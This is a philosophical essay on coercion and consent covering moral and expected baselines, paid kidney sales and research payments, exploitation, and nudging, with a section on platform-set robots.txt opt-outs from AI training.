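In *Coercion* (1987), the best-known defence of the moral baseline, Alan Wertheimer argues that whether a proposal is a threat depends on what the recipient has a right to. His test for coercion has two parts. The proposer must say that if the recipient refuses, he will leave her worse off than she ought to be, and she must have no reasonable choice but to give in.

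Garnett illustrates the view with two cases adapted from Wertheimer. A man urgently needs some medicine. In the first case, a private pharmacist sells it to him for $50, a fair price that he can easily afford. In the second, a public pharmacist whose job is to hand it out free demands a $50 bribe. Either way, the man must pay $50 or go without. Yet only the second pharmacist seems to have coerced him, and he could fairly demand his money back only from her. The difference is that he had a right to get the medicine from her for free.

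The expected baseline can also explain this pair if public pharmacists usually follow the rules, because then the man expects free medicine. But in a country where every pharmacist takes bribes, the bribe counts as an ordinary price by the expected baseline, though it is still a threat by the moral one. As with the slave, the expected baseline gives the wrong answer when the injustice is routine.

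The moral baseline also has difficult cases, and Garnett gives three. A woman tells her boyfriend, who cannot imagine life without her, that she will leave him unless he cuts ties with his religious community. A buyer offers a desperately poor person $1,000 for a kidney, far below the market price. A government threatens drunk drivers with a fair penalty, and a man who often drinks and drives obeys the law to avoid it. The boyfriend, the poor person and the driver have no right to what they stand to lose, so Wertheimer's test finds no coercion. But many people think at least one of the three cases is coercive.

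Wertheimer thought that the moral baseline was one of several useful baselines and that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* explain, the choice depends on what is at issue. For instance, a rescuer who demands $10,000 to save a drowning man offers him something better than what would otherwise happen, but less than he is owed if the rescuer has a duty to save him for free. Wertheimer thought that the millionaire's proposal likewise had no single correct label.

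Critics say that the moral baseline leads to circular arguments. In a later book, Nozick wrote that a worker who must choose between a job and starvation chooses voluntarily if everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights. Suppose the worker complains that the property rights limiting the worker's options are unjust. A defender might answer that the rights are just because people freely agreed to the transactions that produced them. If the worker asks why those agreements were free, the defender might say that nobody violated anybody's rights, but this assumes that the disputed property rights are just.

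Zimmerman makes a related complaint, that under the moral baseline a claim of coercion can't help show that something is unjust. Socialists say that capitalism is unjust partly because it coerces workers. If we had to settle whether capitalism is just before we could say whether it coerces anyone, he writes, "at that point who would care?" He also thinks the moral baseline gives the wrong explanation of why coercion is bad. In his view, the slave owner's proposal is wrong because of what it does to the slave's freedom, whereas under the moral baseline it is wrong because the owner already had a duty not to beat him.

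According to Garnett, defenders of the moral baseline reply that claims of coercion serve a narrower purpose, which is to help show that someone acted wrongly, that the victim deserves less blame, or that an agreement should not bind. The example of the two pharmacists suggests that we cannot draw these conclusions without knowing people's rights. This reasoning is not circular if we can establish those rights without mentioning coercion. The rules of the health service entitle the man to free medicine whether or not anyone made him pay, and finding that the pharmacist coerced him then gives him a reason to demand his $50 back.

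This reply works only when both sides accept the rules, as they probably would in the case of the bribe. If a town's residents complain that a company should not own all the surrounding land, the company cannot use its ownership as the baseline for deciding whether it coerced them.

### Looking at the coercer's power

Scott Anderson thinks baselines became important because philosophers mistakenly focused on the person receiving a proposal rather than the person making it. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008), he imagines asking a very high price for his first edition of Mill's *On Liberty* from someone who is desperate to own it. If we look only at the buyer, we need a baseline to explain how this differs from a robbery, since both involve a demand and an unwelcome consequence. If we look at the seller, we can see the difference without a baseline,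 because he has a book and the robber has a gun.

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, describes coercion as using greater power over someone to constrain what they can do. His central examples are killing, injuring, tying up and locking up, and threats to do these things. On this account, handcuffing someone is coercion, whereas Nozick's account covers only threats. A law against murder is also coercive, even if everyone who obeys it would have done so without the punishment. This power can include control over food, shelter and tools once a system of force protects property.

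A robber with a toy gun seems to be a counterexample, since he has no such power. Anderson replies that the bluff works only because other robbers have used real guns, so the robber's power in effect depends on theirs. Blackmail is harder for the theory to explain, because a blackmailer may threaten someone's interests without being able to stop her from doing much. Anderson counts some cases, such as threatening to reveal that someone is gay where this would put her in danger, but gives less weight to cases where the victim's own bad behaviour left her exposed.

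Anderson also cares about how the power arose. The only person who can pull a man out of a deep hole has great control over him, but finding him there is very different from digging the hole and pushing him in. The philosopher Joan McGregor, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, thinks the origin matters less. She thinks a stronger party can coerce a weaker one by taking advantage of its dependence, if the stronger party can also influence whether something terrible happens to the weaker one.

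### One employer and two histories

Suppose a company is the only employer in an isolated town and pays $8 an hour. Anyone who refuses to work there has almost nothing to live on. In one version, the company bought and shut down other firms that had paid $15 an hour. In the other, the town had no jobs until the company opened a factory. A worker faces the same choice today either way, but some of the tests treat the two versions differently.

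| Test | The company bought up the other jobs | The company found the town poor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected baseline, starting today | Offer | Offer |
| Subtraction baseline | Threat if we subtract the purchases too; offer if we subtract only the job | Offer |
| Zimmerman | Coercive offer, if the old jobs could have lasted | Offer, perhaps exploitative |
| Feinberg | Coercive offer, if refusing is unacceptable | Coercive offer, if refusing is unacceptable |
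| Moral baseline (Wertheimer) | Threat, if the workers had a right to something better | Offer, unless the company owes them more |
| Anderson | Coercion, if the company sought this power to use it on workers | Perhaps exploitation |

Under Nozick's rule, a proposal is a threat if it counts as one against either the expected or the moral baseline, so whether this proposal is a threat depends on the workers' rights. Under Frankfurt's extra conditions, the proposal would be a threat in both versions if $8 is an unfair wage, because the workers need the job and cannot get one elsewhere.

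The expected baseline misses the difference between the two histories because it starts from what people expect today. Suppose the company closed the other firms in January and advertised its own jobs in June. By June, people expect to be unemployed, so the company seems to be helping. But the previous December, a worker expected to earn $15 an hour, and compared with that, refusing the job leaves her far worse off. A company could therefore turn a threat into an offer by waiting a few months. To prevent this, a judge should start the comparison before the stronger party began to change the options.

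Zimmerman and Anderson both separate the two versions, but a different fact could change each verdict. If the other firms were about to go bankrupt anyway, the company did not take away a feasible alternative, and Zimmerman's reason for calling the offer coercive no longer applies. If the company bought the firms only for their land, Anderson's case becomes weaker, because the company was not trying to gain power over workers. Feinberg's test gives the same answer in both versions because a worker who refuses will be equally hungry in each. Under the moral baseline, we can't fill in the first column until we decide whether the company had a right to buy the other firms and close them.

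The history also affects what the workers can reasonably ask for. In the first version, they can ask the company to pay more and to sell the old sites to someone who will reopen them. In the second, the company did not close anything, so their complaint has to be about the wage.

Even after we classify the proposal as an offer or a threat, we may not know whether a worker's agreement binds her. Kiener notes that people who define coercion without moral terms often admit that their definitions cannot directly explain when coercion invalidates consent.

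## Deciding whether agreement to an offer made in need is valid

Suppose the desperately poor man in Garnett's example agrees to sell his kidney for the low price of $1,000. The buyer did nothing to make him poor. She tells him the truth about the operation and will leave him alone if he refuses, but he sees no other way to avoid starving. Under most tests for telling threats from offers, her proposal would count as an offer. A judge could still reach four different verdicts on whether his agreement allows a surgeon to remove the kidney and whether he has any complaint about the deal.

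| Verdict | Does his agreement permit the operation? | What can he complain about? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and fair | Yes | Nothing |
| Valid but exploitative | Yes | The price |
| Partly valid | Only together with another strong reason | The operation, even if the surgeon was right to do it |
| Invalid | No | The operation, which was an assault |

### Coercion as a wrong and coercion as a bad

Garnett thinks people disagree about whether the buyer coerces the seller partly because they are asking different questions.

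When a seller agrees to a buyer's offer out of need, some people ask whether the buyer wronged him, whether he is fully to blame for what he did, and whether anyone may hold him to the deal. The relevant kind of coercion for these questions is the kind that wrongs the person coerced. If the seller has no right to the buyer's money, she does not coerce him in this sense, and his consent is valid.

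Others care about coercion as a bad because they want to know how well the seller's life is going. Garnett explains the difference with an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. A parent who makes a child eat broccoli takes away some of the good the child gets from deciding for herself, perhaps with good reason. Anyone who makes a competent adult eat broccoli also violates her right to decide. Garnett thinks Marx had coercion as a bad in mind when he called wage labour coerced, since Marx was discussing workers' alienation, not whether their contracts were valid.

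A robber with a gun coerces his victim in both senses. Garnett's example of the wrong without the bad is a corrupt customs official who threatens to seize a very rich traveller's necktie unless the traveller pays $100. A new tie would cost $110, so the traveller pays. He has a right to get his money back, but he could easily have refused. The kidney seller is in the opposite position, because the buyer has violated none of his rights but he has no acceptable alternative to selling.

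Garnett gives three conditions for coercion as a bad when it works through a person's options. The first, forced action, requires that the person act because he believes this is his only way to avoid something unacceptably bad. The seller meets this condition because he expects to starve if he doesn't sell. Someone on a decent salary who takes a better-paid job does not meet it, however tempting the job. Garnett judges what is unacceptably bad by the person's own standards, so if the seller had come to revere poverty and no longer minded it, the buyer's offer would not coerce him.

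The action must also come about through another person's will. Someone must have deliberately got him to act, either by helping to make it true that he has no other way out or by deceiving him into thinking so. The buyer meets this condition even though she closed off none of his options. Before she came along he had no way to avoid starving, and her offer made it true that he has exactly one, which is to give her a kidney. A passer-by who only told him about the buyer would not have made that true, and so would not have subjected him to the passer-by's own will. Pettit, by contrast, does not count an ordinary offer that someone can refuse as interference.

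Finally, the seller is coerced only if the will he serves is not his own. The buyer wants a kidney and the seller wants to eat, so the seller is serving a purpose he does not share. Garnett describes a version in which the two are friends. The buyer is too poor to give money away, but she can resell the kidney, pass most of the proceeds to the seller and keep a small cut that he is glad for her to have. Each then acts partly for the other's sake, and she does not coerce him.

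In the original case, all three conditions hold. The buyer coerces the seller in a way that is bad for him, but his consent is valid and he is probably better off overall. Garnett adds that the buyer would coerce him just as much by offering a million dollars, because he would be equally unable to refuse, but it would be much harder to say that she was exploiting him. The coercion depends on how bad the seller's alternative to selling is, while the exploitation depends on the terms of the offer.

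### Paying people to take part in research

Research ethics committees, which approve or reject studies on people, face a similar problem when scientists want to pay poor people to take part. In *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, Millum and Garnett (2019) imagine a trial of a blood pressure drug in a low-income African country. Participants would get about $100 in an area where most people live on less than a dollar a day. The committee will approve the trial only if the payment is much smaller, because it considers $100 coercive.

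Many people in research ethics worry that paying participants can coerce them. Millum and Garnett cite a survey in which 82 per cent of respondents said it would be coercion if participants felt that the payment left them no reasonable alternative to taking part. 65 per cent called it coercion even if the payment merely got people to join who otherwise would not have. Most philosophers who have written on the subject think it is a mistake to call these payments coercion, because an offer of money doesn't threaten anyone.

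Millum and Garnett think the committee is right to worry about coercion but wrong to respond by cutting the payment. Someone so desperate that she would take part for a dollar is no freer to refuse than someone who would hold out for $100. Cutting the payment therefore leaves her poorer and just as subject to the researchers' will, unless the payment becomes too small to help with her poverty at all. Even a large payment may not be coercive. Most American students who get $5,000 for catching influenza in a study, for example, would have tolerable lives without the money.

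Millum and Garnett use an example to show that coercion as a bad can leave consent valid. A study gives free treatment to people with HIV, many of whom lack adequate insurance and could not get treatment elsewhere. In return, the researchers use their samples and records to study immune disorders. A patient who has no interest in that research meets all three of Garnett's conditions. Yet the study seems permissible and even admirable, and few would say that the researchers lack these patients' valid consent.

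On this view, a committee should count coercion as one harm among others. Researchers can avoid it by recruiting people who have acceptable alternatives or who share the study's aims, such as dying patients who want to help find a cure for future patients. Otherwise, they can pay participants more to compensate for it.

The philosopher Alex John London (2019) rejects this approach in *Freedom From Subjection to the Will of Others*. He argues that if the right to autonomy includes a right not to be subject to another's will, every coercive offer violates a right, and Garnett's two kinds of coercion become one. Even if there is no such right, consent has to be free, and Millum and Garnett themselves describe subjection as a kind of unfreedom.

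In *Response to Open Peer Commentaries*, Millum and Garnett (2020) point out that on London's view it would be wrong to run the HIV study. They also note that people make most decisions with too little thought or information, or from a poor set of options. If consent required perfect autonomy, hardly anyone could give it. This is a good answer, but it gives a judge no way to decide how much subjection is too much. Millum and Garnett allow that some extreme cases may undermine consent, but do not say whether selling a kidney to avoid starvation could be one of them.

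London would keep payments fairly low, apart from compensation for time and expenses, so that people join a study because they value the treatment or want to contribute to the common good. He also argues on scientific grounds that people who take part in trial after trial become less like the general population, because they have taken so many unusual drugs. That is a problem with the data, not with anyone's consent, and limiting how often people can enrol would address it more directly.

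Others think committees are too cautious about payment. Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch, in *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?*, observe that people usually object when someone fails to pay for goods and services outside of research. *Payment in challenge studies*, which is about research that deliberately infects volunteers, argues that exaggerated fears of coercion can lead to unfair underpayment and sometimes exploitation. In the open letter *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants*, Abadie, Anderson and colleagues (2025) write that many oversight bodies still prefer minimal payment by default.

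### The blackmail case

Maximilian Kiener thinks Garnett's distinction cannot tell us when consent is valid. In *Consent, Threats, and Offers* (2019), he imagines that Roger, who runs a clinical trial, threatens to report Peter's drug crimes to the police unless Peter enrols. Roger has a right to report the crimes, and perhaps a duty, so he is not proposing to violate Peter's rights, and this is not coercion as a wrong. It is coercion as a bad, because Peter enrols only to avoid prosecution. On Millum and Garnett's account, Peter's consent could then be valid, but it seems clearly invalid.

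Kiener's explanation is that Roger misuses the power to report a crime by tying it to something unrelated. He cites an English judgment in which the questions are whether the demand had reasonable grounds and whether honest people would think the threat a proper way to back it up.

Kiener then changes the story to remove the threat. The police are already investigating Peter, and Roger offers to destroy a crucial piece of evidence if Peter enrols. If Peter refuses, Roger will do nothing. Kiener thinks Peter's consent is still invalid, even though Roger has made a genuine offer.

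Millum and Garnett reply that blackmail is an old problem for the rights-based account of coercion, which they adopted but did not set out to defend. They say that a better version of that account might explain blackmail, or that blackmail might not invalidate consent after all, and that their account of coercion as a bad survives either way. Their account does survive, but the problem weakens their argument that poor people's consent is valid. They relied on the fact that an offer of payment violates no rights, and the blackmail case suggests that consent can be invalid even when nobody proposes to violate any rights.

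Dougherty's principle in *Why does duress undermine consent?* may fill the gap. He holds that consent is normally invalid if it results from someone attaching a penalty to refusal. Roger would penalise Peter for refusing by reporting him to the police, whereas the kidney buyer would walk away. The principle does not cover Roger's offer to destroy evidence, since he threatens no penalty there. But much of what is wrong with that offer is that obstructing justice wrongs the public. If Roger offered to pay for a good defence lawyer instead, Peter would be just as desperate, but his consent would look much more like that of an ordinary paid volunteer.

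### When other people's injustice caused the need

The case for calling a kidney seller's consent invalid is stronger if someone else wrongfully made him poor. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* argues that a lack of options does not itself invalidate consent, but may do so if other people's coercive acts or omissions caused it. A cancer patient whose only options are unpleasant treatments or the disease can validly consent to treatment, but someone who gives a kidney to an assailant's sister because the assailant will otherwise kill him does not validly consent. If the seller is starving because officials stole his land, he may seem more like the assailant's victim than like the patient.

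Enoch (2024) argues in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* that background injustice can't generally invalidate consent, because most real transactions involve some, and almost no consent would then be valid. In one of his examples, a man hires a bodyguard only because a thug has threatened to beat him up, but he still owes the bodyguard the fee.

The kidney buyer is more like the bodyguard than like the assailant's sister. The sister receives the kidney that the assailant demanded from his victim. The officials who stole the seller's land did not tell him to sell anything, and the buyer offers him a way out of trouble she did not cause.

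One possible compromise is to treat the agreement as partly valid. In *Consenting Under Coercion*, Bajaj and Tomlin (2023) argue that when one person severely coerces another into dealing with a third, the victim's consent can weaken the third person's duty to her without removing it. The third person may then act only if he has another strong reason, and he still wrongs her if he does. In a low-stakes example, someone threatens to smash a woman's vase unless her friend smashes her teapot. She doesn't mind which she loses, but she asks her friend to smash the teapot. Bajaj and Tomlin think he may do it, because her request is a strong enough reason to outweigh the weakened duty. If she had only said that he could smash it if he wanted to, he should not have done so.

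Bajaj and Tomlin's account, on which consent can be only partly valid, fits the assailant's victim well. A surgeon who takes the victim's kidney to save the victim's life may be doing the right thing, but has something to regret. The account is less plausible for someone who is simply poor. If poverty made consent only partly valid, an employer who gave a starving person a good job at a good wage would wrong him by accepting his work. Bajaj and Tomlin designed their account for threats, and it is better to apply it only to threats.

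Enoch holds that people always consent to one thing rather than another. On this view, the kidney seller agreed to lose a kidney rather than starve. He did not agree to take $1,000 rather than a fair price, because nobody offered him a fair price. He is like the voter who accepted a school budget of 80 because the fallback was 20. His agreement can therefore permit the operation without justifying the price.

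### How a deal can help someone and still exploit him

One person can exploit another even if both gain. Suppose the seller would accept anything over $800 for his kidney and the buyer would pay up to $50,000. At a price of $1,000, he gets $200 more than his minimum and she pays $49,000 less than her maximum. She gets nearly all the benefit because he is too poor to hold out for more. Wertheimer suggested judging fairness by the price people would reach in an idealised market, where nobody could profit from the other side's desperation.

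Exploitation requires an unfair split of the benefits, so a low payment is not always exploitative. Millum and Garnett point out that if a study brings the researchers hardly any benefit, a small payment may be a fair share. A participant who needed the money too much to refuse would still be subject to the researchers' will.

The idea that a beneficial deal can be wrong is puzzling. Suppose the buyer had no duty to help the seller. If she had walked away, he would have starved, but he would have had no valid complaint against her. Instead she made him better off, with his agreement, and it is hard to see how that could be morally worse than doing nothing. Philosophers use the name "nonworseness claim" for the view that it cannot be worse.

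Some people compare a kidney sale with no sale and conclude that exploitation with consent is not a serious wrong. Others compare it with the fair deal the buyer could have made. Millum and Garnett give a parallel from research. A scientist may run a study that benefits its participants overall, but she may not add a risky liver biopsy on the off-chance of finding something interesting, even if the participants would still benefit overall. She had no duty to run the study, but if she runs it, she must not impose risks without good reason. Similarly, the buyer could have stayed out of the kidney market, but if she buys, she should pay a fair price.

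The comparison explains why the low price is wrong, but it also seems to imply that a buyer who will never pay a fair price ought to walk away and let the seller starve. Separating how well the seller does from whether he has a complaint avoids this implication. He is much better off with the low-price deal than with none, even though only the deal gives him a complaint against the buyer. Somebody who cares about him should therefore prefer the deal, and can still say that the buyer owes him more.

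Another reply considers the combined effect of many sales. *Just Bargains*, by the philosopher Jeffrey Gauthier, cites Norman Daniels's argument that a permanent market in dangerous jobs with extra pay tends to increase the inequalities that lead people to take those jobs. Similarly, selling a kidney cheaply may help the seller, but many such sales may leave later sellers in a weaker position.

### Who pays when a court voids the agreement

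The strongest objection to voiding the seller's consent is that it takes away the option he thought best when he has very few others. A rule against agreements made in desperate need would hardly affect richer people, because they seldom make any. Enforcing it would also mean telling a competent adult that his decision does not count because he is poor.

In a case Wertheimer discussed, a millionaire offers to pay for a child's treatment if the mother has sex with him. Wertheimer argued that banning such offers would not make the millionaire generous, so the mother would lose her only way to save the child. He compared her to a patient with gangrene who must lose a leg or die. The patient has no real choice either, but nobody thinks the surgeon who amputates has committed battery.

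Wertheimer did support some bans. Employers who are forbidden to demand sex in return for a job will still need workers, so they will hire people on better terms. He therefore judged a ban by whether it would lead the stronger party to make a better offer or no offer at all.

Whether a minimum price helps someone selling a kidney depends on the buyer. Suppose the seller would accept $1,000, but the law sets a minimum of $20,000. A buyer who would pay up to $50,000 can still buy the kidney, and the seller gets $19,000 more. If she would pay only $5,000, he gets nothing. He may also lose the sale to someone healthier who would sell for $20,000 but not for $1,000.

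Gauthier thinks Wertheimer's test is too narrow. He asks what each person would most like, and why she cannot have it. The gangrene patient would like to keep both her life and her leg, which no doctor can give her. The mother would like her child to have the treatment without sleeping with anyone, and a government that paid for children's surgery could arrange that. Gauthier adds that most people strongly prefer to keep money out of their sexual choices, so only the very worst off would accept offers like the millionaire's. They are also the least able to bargain, and each bad deal lowers what others in their position can expect. A ban may therefore protect poor women as a group, even if some of them lose by it.

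This is a prediction about how markets develop. It may be accurate for sexual offers but not for paid research, and it doesn't help a mother whose child is ill now. Gauthier's point about the government is more persuasive, but it is a clearer reason to pay for the surgery than to ban the offer.

In principle, the law can act against the person who set the options without invalidating the other person's agreement, and many people hope this avoids the difficulty. A court can hold that a kidney seller validly consented to the operation and still fine the buyer or make her pay more. This avoids insulting the seller, but it does not always protect his options. If the law punishes only buyers and deters them, he will have nobody to sell to. If a court orders the buyer to pay the difference between $1,000 and a fair price, this seller clearly benefits, but later buyers will expect the same order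 and treat the fair price as a minimum.

Raising the seller's fallback avoids this problem. If he had enough to eat, he could refuse the $1,000 and still accept a better offer. But a judge or a research committee can rarely do much about poverty. The bioethicist Danielle Wenner objected that Millum and Garnett license the rich to dominate the weak by allowing well-paid studies of desperate people. Millum and Garnett agreed with her that society should remove the need that makes people vulnerable, but said researchers also have to decide what to do in the meantime. If researchers refuse to recruit poor people, they withhold money and treatment from those who need them most. A committee uneasy about the $100 drug trial would do better to ask that participants be paid $200 than to insist on $10.

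## Checking how the options are presented

Even when the options are good and nobody is in need, people's choices can depend on how someone presents them. An employer can ask new staff to tick a box to join the pension scheme, or enrol them all and let them tick a box to leave. The staff have the same two options either way, but as Schmidt (2017) explains in *The Power to Nudge*, automatic enrolment can greatly increase the number of people with a pension, because people often keep whatever they get by doing nothing.

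The *default* is what a person gets if she does nothing. It can differ from her fallback. If the employer enrols everyone in a pension, for example, the default is the pension and the fallback is no pension.

Choice architecture also includes order, framing and friction. A cafeteria that puts apples at eye level sells more of them, as Schmidt and Engelen (2020) note in *The ethics of nudging*. Framing is the way someone describes an option. A surgeon can say that ninety out of a hundred patients are alive five years after surgery, or that ten are dead. Both are true, but patients are more likely to agree to the operation after hearing the first. Friction is the effort an option takes, such as one click to accept tracking and five to refuse it. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites research in which making healthy food easier to reach had a larger effect on eating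 than nutrition labels or attractive graphics did.

The 2008 book *Nudge*, by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, made these techniques popular with governments. They define a nudge as something that predictably changes people's behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives" and is easy and cheap to avoid.

Companies use the same techniques for their own benefit. A *dark pattern* is a design that steers people into something that benefits the company and that they would probably refuse if asked plainly. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, whom Schmidt cites, describe similar tricks offline and call them "phishing". Gyms, for instance, lock people into long contracts and profit from their optimism about how often they will exercise.

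Thaler and Sunstein's claim that a nudge leaves every option open is true of the pension scheme, but it can be false when an option is made hard to take. A company that requires an hour on the phone to cancel a subscription has changed the options by making cancelling harder. And a person who can't find the button for refusing can't refuse in practice. Even where the claim is true, it is a reply only to the objection that options are missing. An employee who never noticed the box could have left the pension scheme, but her silence is not evidence that she wanted to join.

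### How much presentation changes what people do

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found that nudges had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. An effect of that size on IQ would be about six and a half points.

This average may be far too high because studies are more likely to be published if they find an effect (publication bias). Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that estimates how many disappointing results are missing. They calculated two corrected averages, one from all the results and one from only the most precise result in each study.

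| Kind of nudge | Before correction | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information (such as framing) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure (such as defaults and effort) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance (such as reminders) | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Defaults and effort, the nudges that matter most on a consent form, belong to the only category where the evidence remained inconclusive. When Maier and colleagues used all the results, the plausible range for that category's effect was 0 to 0.43.

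An average near zero can also hide large effects. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the correction assumes the true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. In the published data, 91 per cent of effects are positive, so a symmetrical spread around zero implies that researchers left many negative results unpublished. But the data would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing, a few worked very well and hardly any backfired, so we can't tell from the statistics alone which explanation is true.

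The studies also differ so much that it is unclear what the average describes. The largest effect came from a cafeteria where customers ate more on days when it served bigger portions. Serving more food changes the option itself and not only how it is presented.

Government trials avoid much of the publication problem. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the records of every trial, published or not, by two teams that test nudges for American public agencies. They compared 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 papers from academic journals. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the researchers wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the journal papers, but by only 1.4 points in the government trials, from 17.2 to 18.6 per cent.

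In the published version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, which the small size of many academic experiments made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Even the figure of 1.4 may be a little high. In *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) found inconclusive statistical evidence that the government teams had also reported their results selectively.

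The government trials behind these figures mostly tested letters and emails that simplified a message, reminded people of something or told them what others do. DellaVigna and Linos left out the single trial that changed a default, and they note that defaults tend to have larger effects. A company might cite the figures to argue that the layout of its consent form hardly matters, but they don't cover forms with a box already ticked, which need to be judged on evidence about pre-ticked boxes.

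### Cookie notices and opt-outs from AI training

Some of that evidence comes from cookie notices, which ask website visitors to accept tracking. Utz and colleagues studied these notices on working websites in 2019. Lawenda (2026) reports in *Who sets the consent signal?* that preselected options, nudging and the position of the notice all changed how visitors responded. Moving a notice gives visitors no new options or facts, so a change in the consent rate after the move can't reflect a better-informed decision about tracking.

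A notice without a preselected answer may not reveal much either. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2015), in *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet*, argued that people tend to click OK on almost any request that appears on their screens, especially if they can't use the service otherwise. Lawenda cites research that found notices that recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything, in which case there is no agreement whose validity could be assessed.

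Lawenda's own study examines a default that favours refusal. European Union law lets developers copy lawfully accessible web pages for text and data mining unless the rights holder has expressly opted out. Websites usually opt out of AI training with a line in robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may collect. In October 2026, Lawenda checked almost 3.5 million working sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, using lists from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. He then compared the sites' robots.txt files with the templates of companies that host or build websites, to find out who had written each opt-out.

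Few sites opted out, with rates ranging from 0.70 per cent on the German list to 3.82 per cent on the Czech one. A single template, from the online shop platform Shoptet, produced 78 per cent of the Czech opt-outs and 70 per cent of the Slovak ones. Shoptet preselects a setting that forbids AI training, which merchants can change. Without that template, the Czech rate would have been 0.84 per cent.

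| Company | Opt-out setting at the start | Share of its sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | On | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech shops) | On | 60.3% |
| Cloudflare (a web delivery and security company) | Off | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace (a website builder) | Off | 0.19% |

The customers of these companies may differ in other ways, so the table does not prove that the defaults caused the whole gap. The timing at Shoptet is stronger evidence. Lawenda looked at archived files from 25 of its shops, and on 23 of them the opt-out first appeared between early August and mid-September 2026. So many merchants are unlikely to have independently decided to refuse AI training in the same few weeks.

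Shoptet's share of opt-outs on the whole Slovak web is probably much smaller than on Lawenda's list. Common Crawl does not collect pages from sites that block it, so a list built from its archive leaves out many owners who refused on their own initiative. In a random sample of registered Slovak domains, company defaults produced 30 per cent of the opt-outs, compared with 71 per cent on the list.

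Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets for its users "delegated consent". The phrase overstates the merchants' role if it suggests that they handed the decision to Shoptet. Some may have seen the setting and been content to leave it, while others may not know it exists. Nobody can tell from their files which merchants knew. The opt-outs reflect a decision that Shoptet made and most merchants did not reverse.

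For the same reason, a missing opt-out doesn't show that a merchant agrees to AI training. A merchant who had never thought about the subject had no opt-out in July and one in September, though her wishes hadn't changed. In ordinary morality this uncertainty would favour refusal, because consent, unlike refusal, needs some sign of agreement. A visitor may not take an ornament just because its owner said nothing. EU law reverses this rule for text and data mining, so developers may copy when the owner says nothing.

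Courts may therefore have to decide whether a platform's default counts as the owner's own act. Lawenda describes a German case in which an appeal court treated an image agency's opt-out as the photographer's. But that agency was acting under a contract with the photographer. A merchant who has never heard of the setting has a weaker claim to have opted out through Shoptet, and she may not own the rights to everything in her shop.

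### Whether the power to nudge is domination

Some critics object to nudging even when it helps people. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom Schmidt quotes, write that deliberate shaping of choices "imposes the will of one agent on another", even if chance would have influenced those choices just as strongly. They compare a law requiring seat belts with a subliminal message telling people to brush their teeth. A driver who hates the law knows why she is wearing the belt, but a man who brushes his teeth because of the message can't object to it, because he doesn't know that anyone has influenced him.

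The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff objects to this as a form of domination. He argues that permission to nudge gives a government more arbitrary power over its citizens, which makes them less free even before it nudges anyone. His argument depends on nudges being hard to notice, because people are dominated by a power unless they control it, and they can't control nudges they don't notice.

Schmidt replies that nudges need not be hard to see. His test is whether a watchful person could spot each nudge with reasonable effort and understand its purpose, even if not everyone notices it. Most other policies also go unnoticed by some people. For example, few car buyers know which safety rules shaped their car. Subliminal messages would fail the test even if the government announced that it was using them, because nobody could spot a particular message.

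People must also be able to control the nudges they can see. Schmidt borrows an example from Pettit in which someone who wants to eat less sugar gives her partner the key to the sweet cupboard, but can get it back at a day's notice. Her partner interferes with her snacking on terms she controls. If she had given the key away for good, she would have consented to her partner's power without keeping any control over it. For government nudges, Schmidt's requirements include elections, independent courts and regulators, and campaign groups that can challenge a nudge both before and after it begins.

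Schmidt gives the example of a Dutch law on organ donation, which the upper house passed by 38 votes to 36 in 2018. Residents become donors unless they opt out. He says that the government must send each of them two letters explaining this and notify them once they are on the register, and that they can opt out at any time.

Some evidence suggests that nudges still work when people know about them. Schmidt cites an experiment on advance directives, documents in which people say what medical care they would want if they became unable to decide. Telling people about the default didn't make it less effective. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, likewise cites evidence that disclosing a nudge does not change how susceptible people are to it, though they are more susceptible if they already wanted the option.

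If people follow a default just as often after a warning, a government can nudge openly and still be effective. But the warning does little to protect the people choosing, because it has not given them much more control over their answers. It mainly helps journalists, regulators and campaigners, who can object on their behalf. Transparency therefore does little to reduce domination unless somebody has the power to change the nudge.

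Small effects do not fully answer the critics either. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, Dung (2025) argues that a nudge that is objectionable because it is hidden remains objectionable when it works less well than people thought. He is right about secrecy, but domination also requires power over someone, and a letter that changes what one person in 70 does gives its sender very little power. The domination objection is much stronger against a default that most people keep.

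A private company could meet Schmidt's first condition by publishing its defaults, the reasons for them and the results of its tests. Shoptet partly does this already, because its help pages describe the preselected settings. But Schmidt thinks companies are rarely so open. For example, a company may say that it renews subscriptions automatically for its customers' convenience when its real reason is that many will forget to cancel.

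Control is harder for a company to provide, because its managers answer mainly to shareholders and customers can't vote them out. Customers may be able to leave, which limits the company's power over them but doesn't let them decide what it does next. A company could give users more control by letting each user choose her own defaults or by giving a users' council a binding vote on them, but few companies have much reason to do either.

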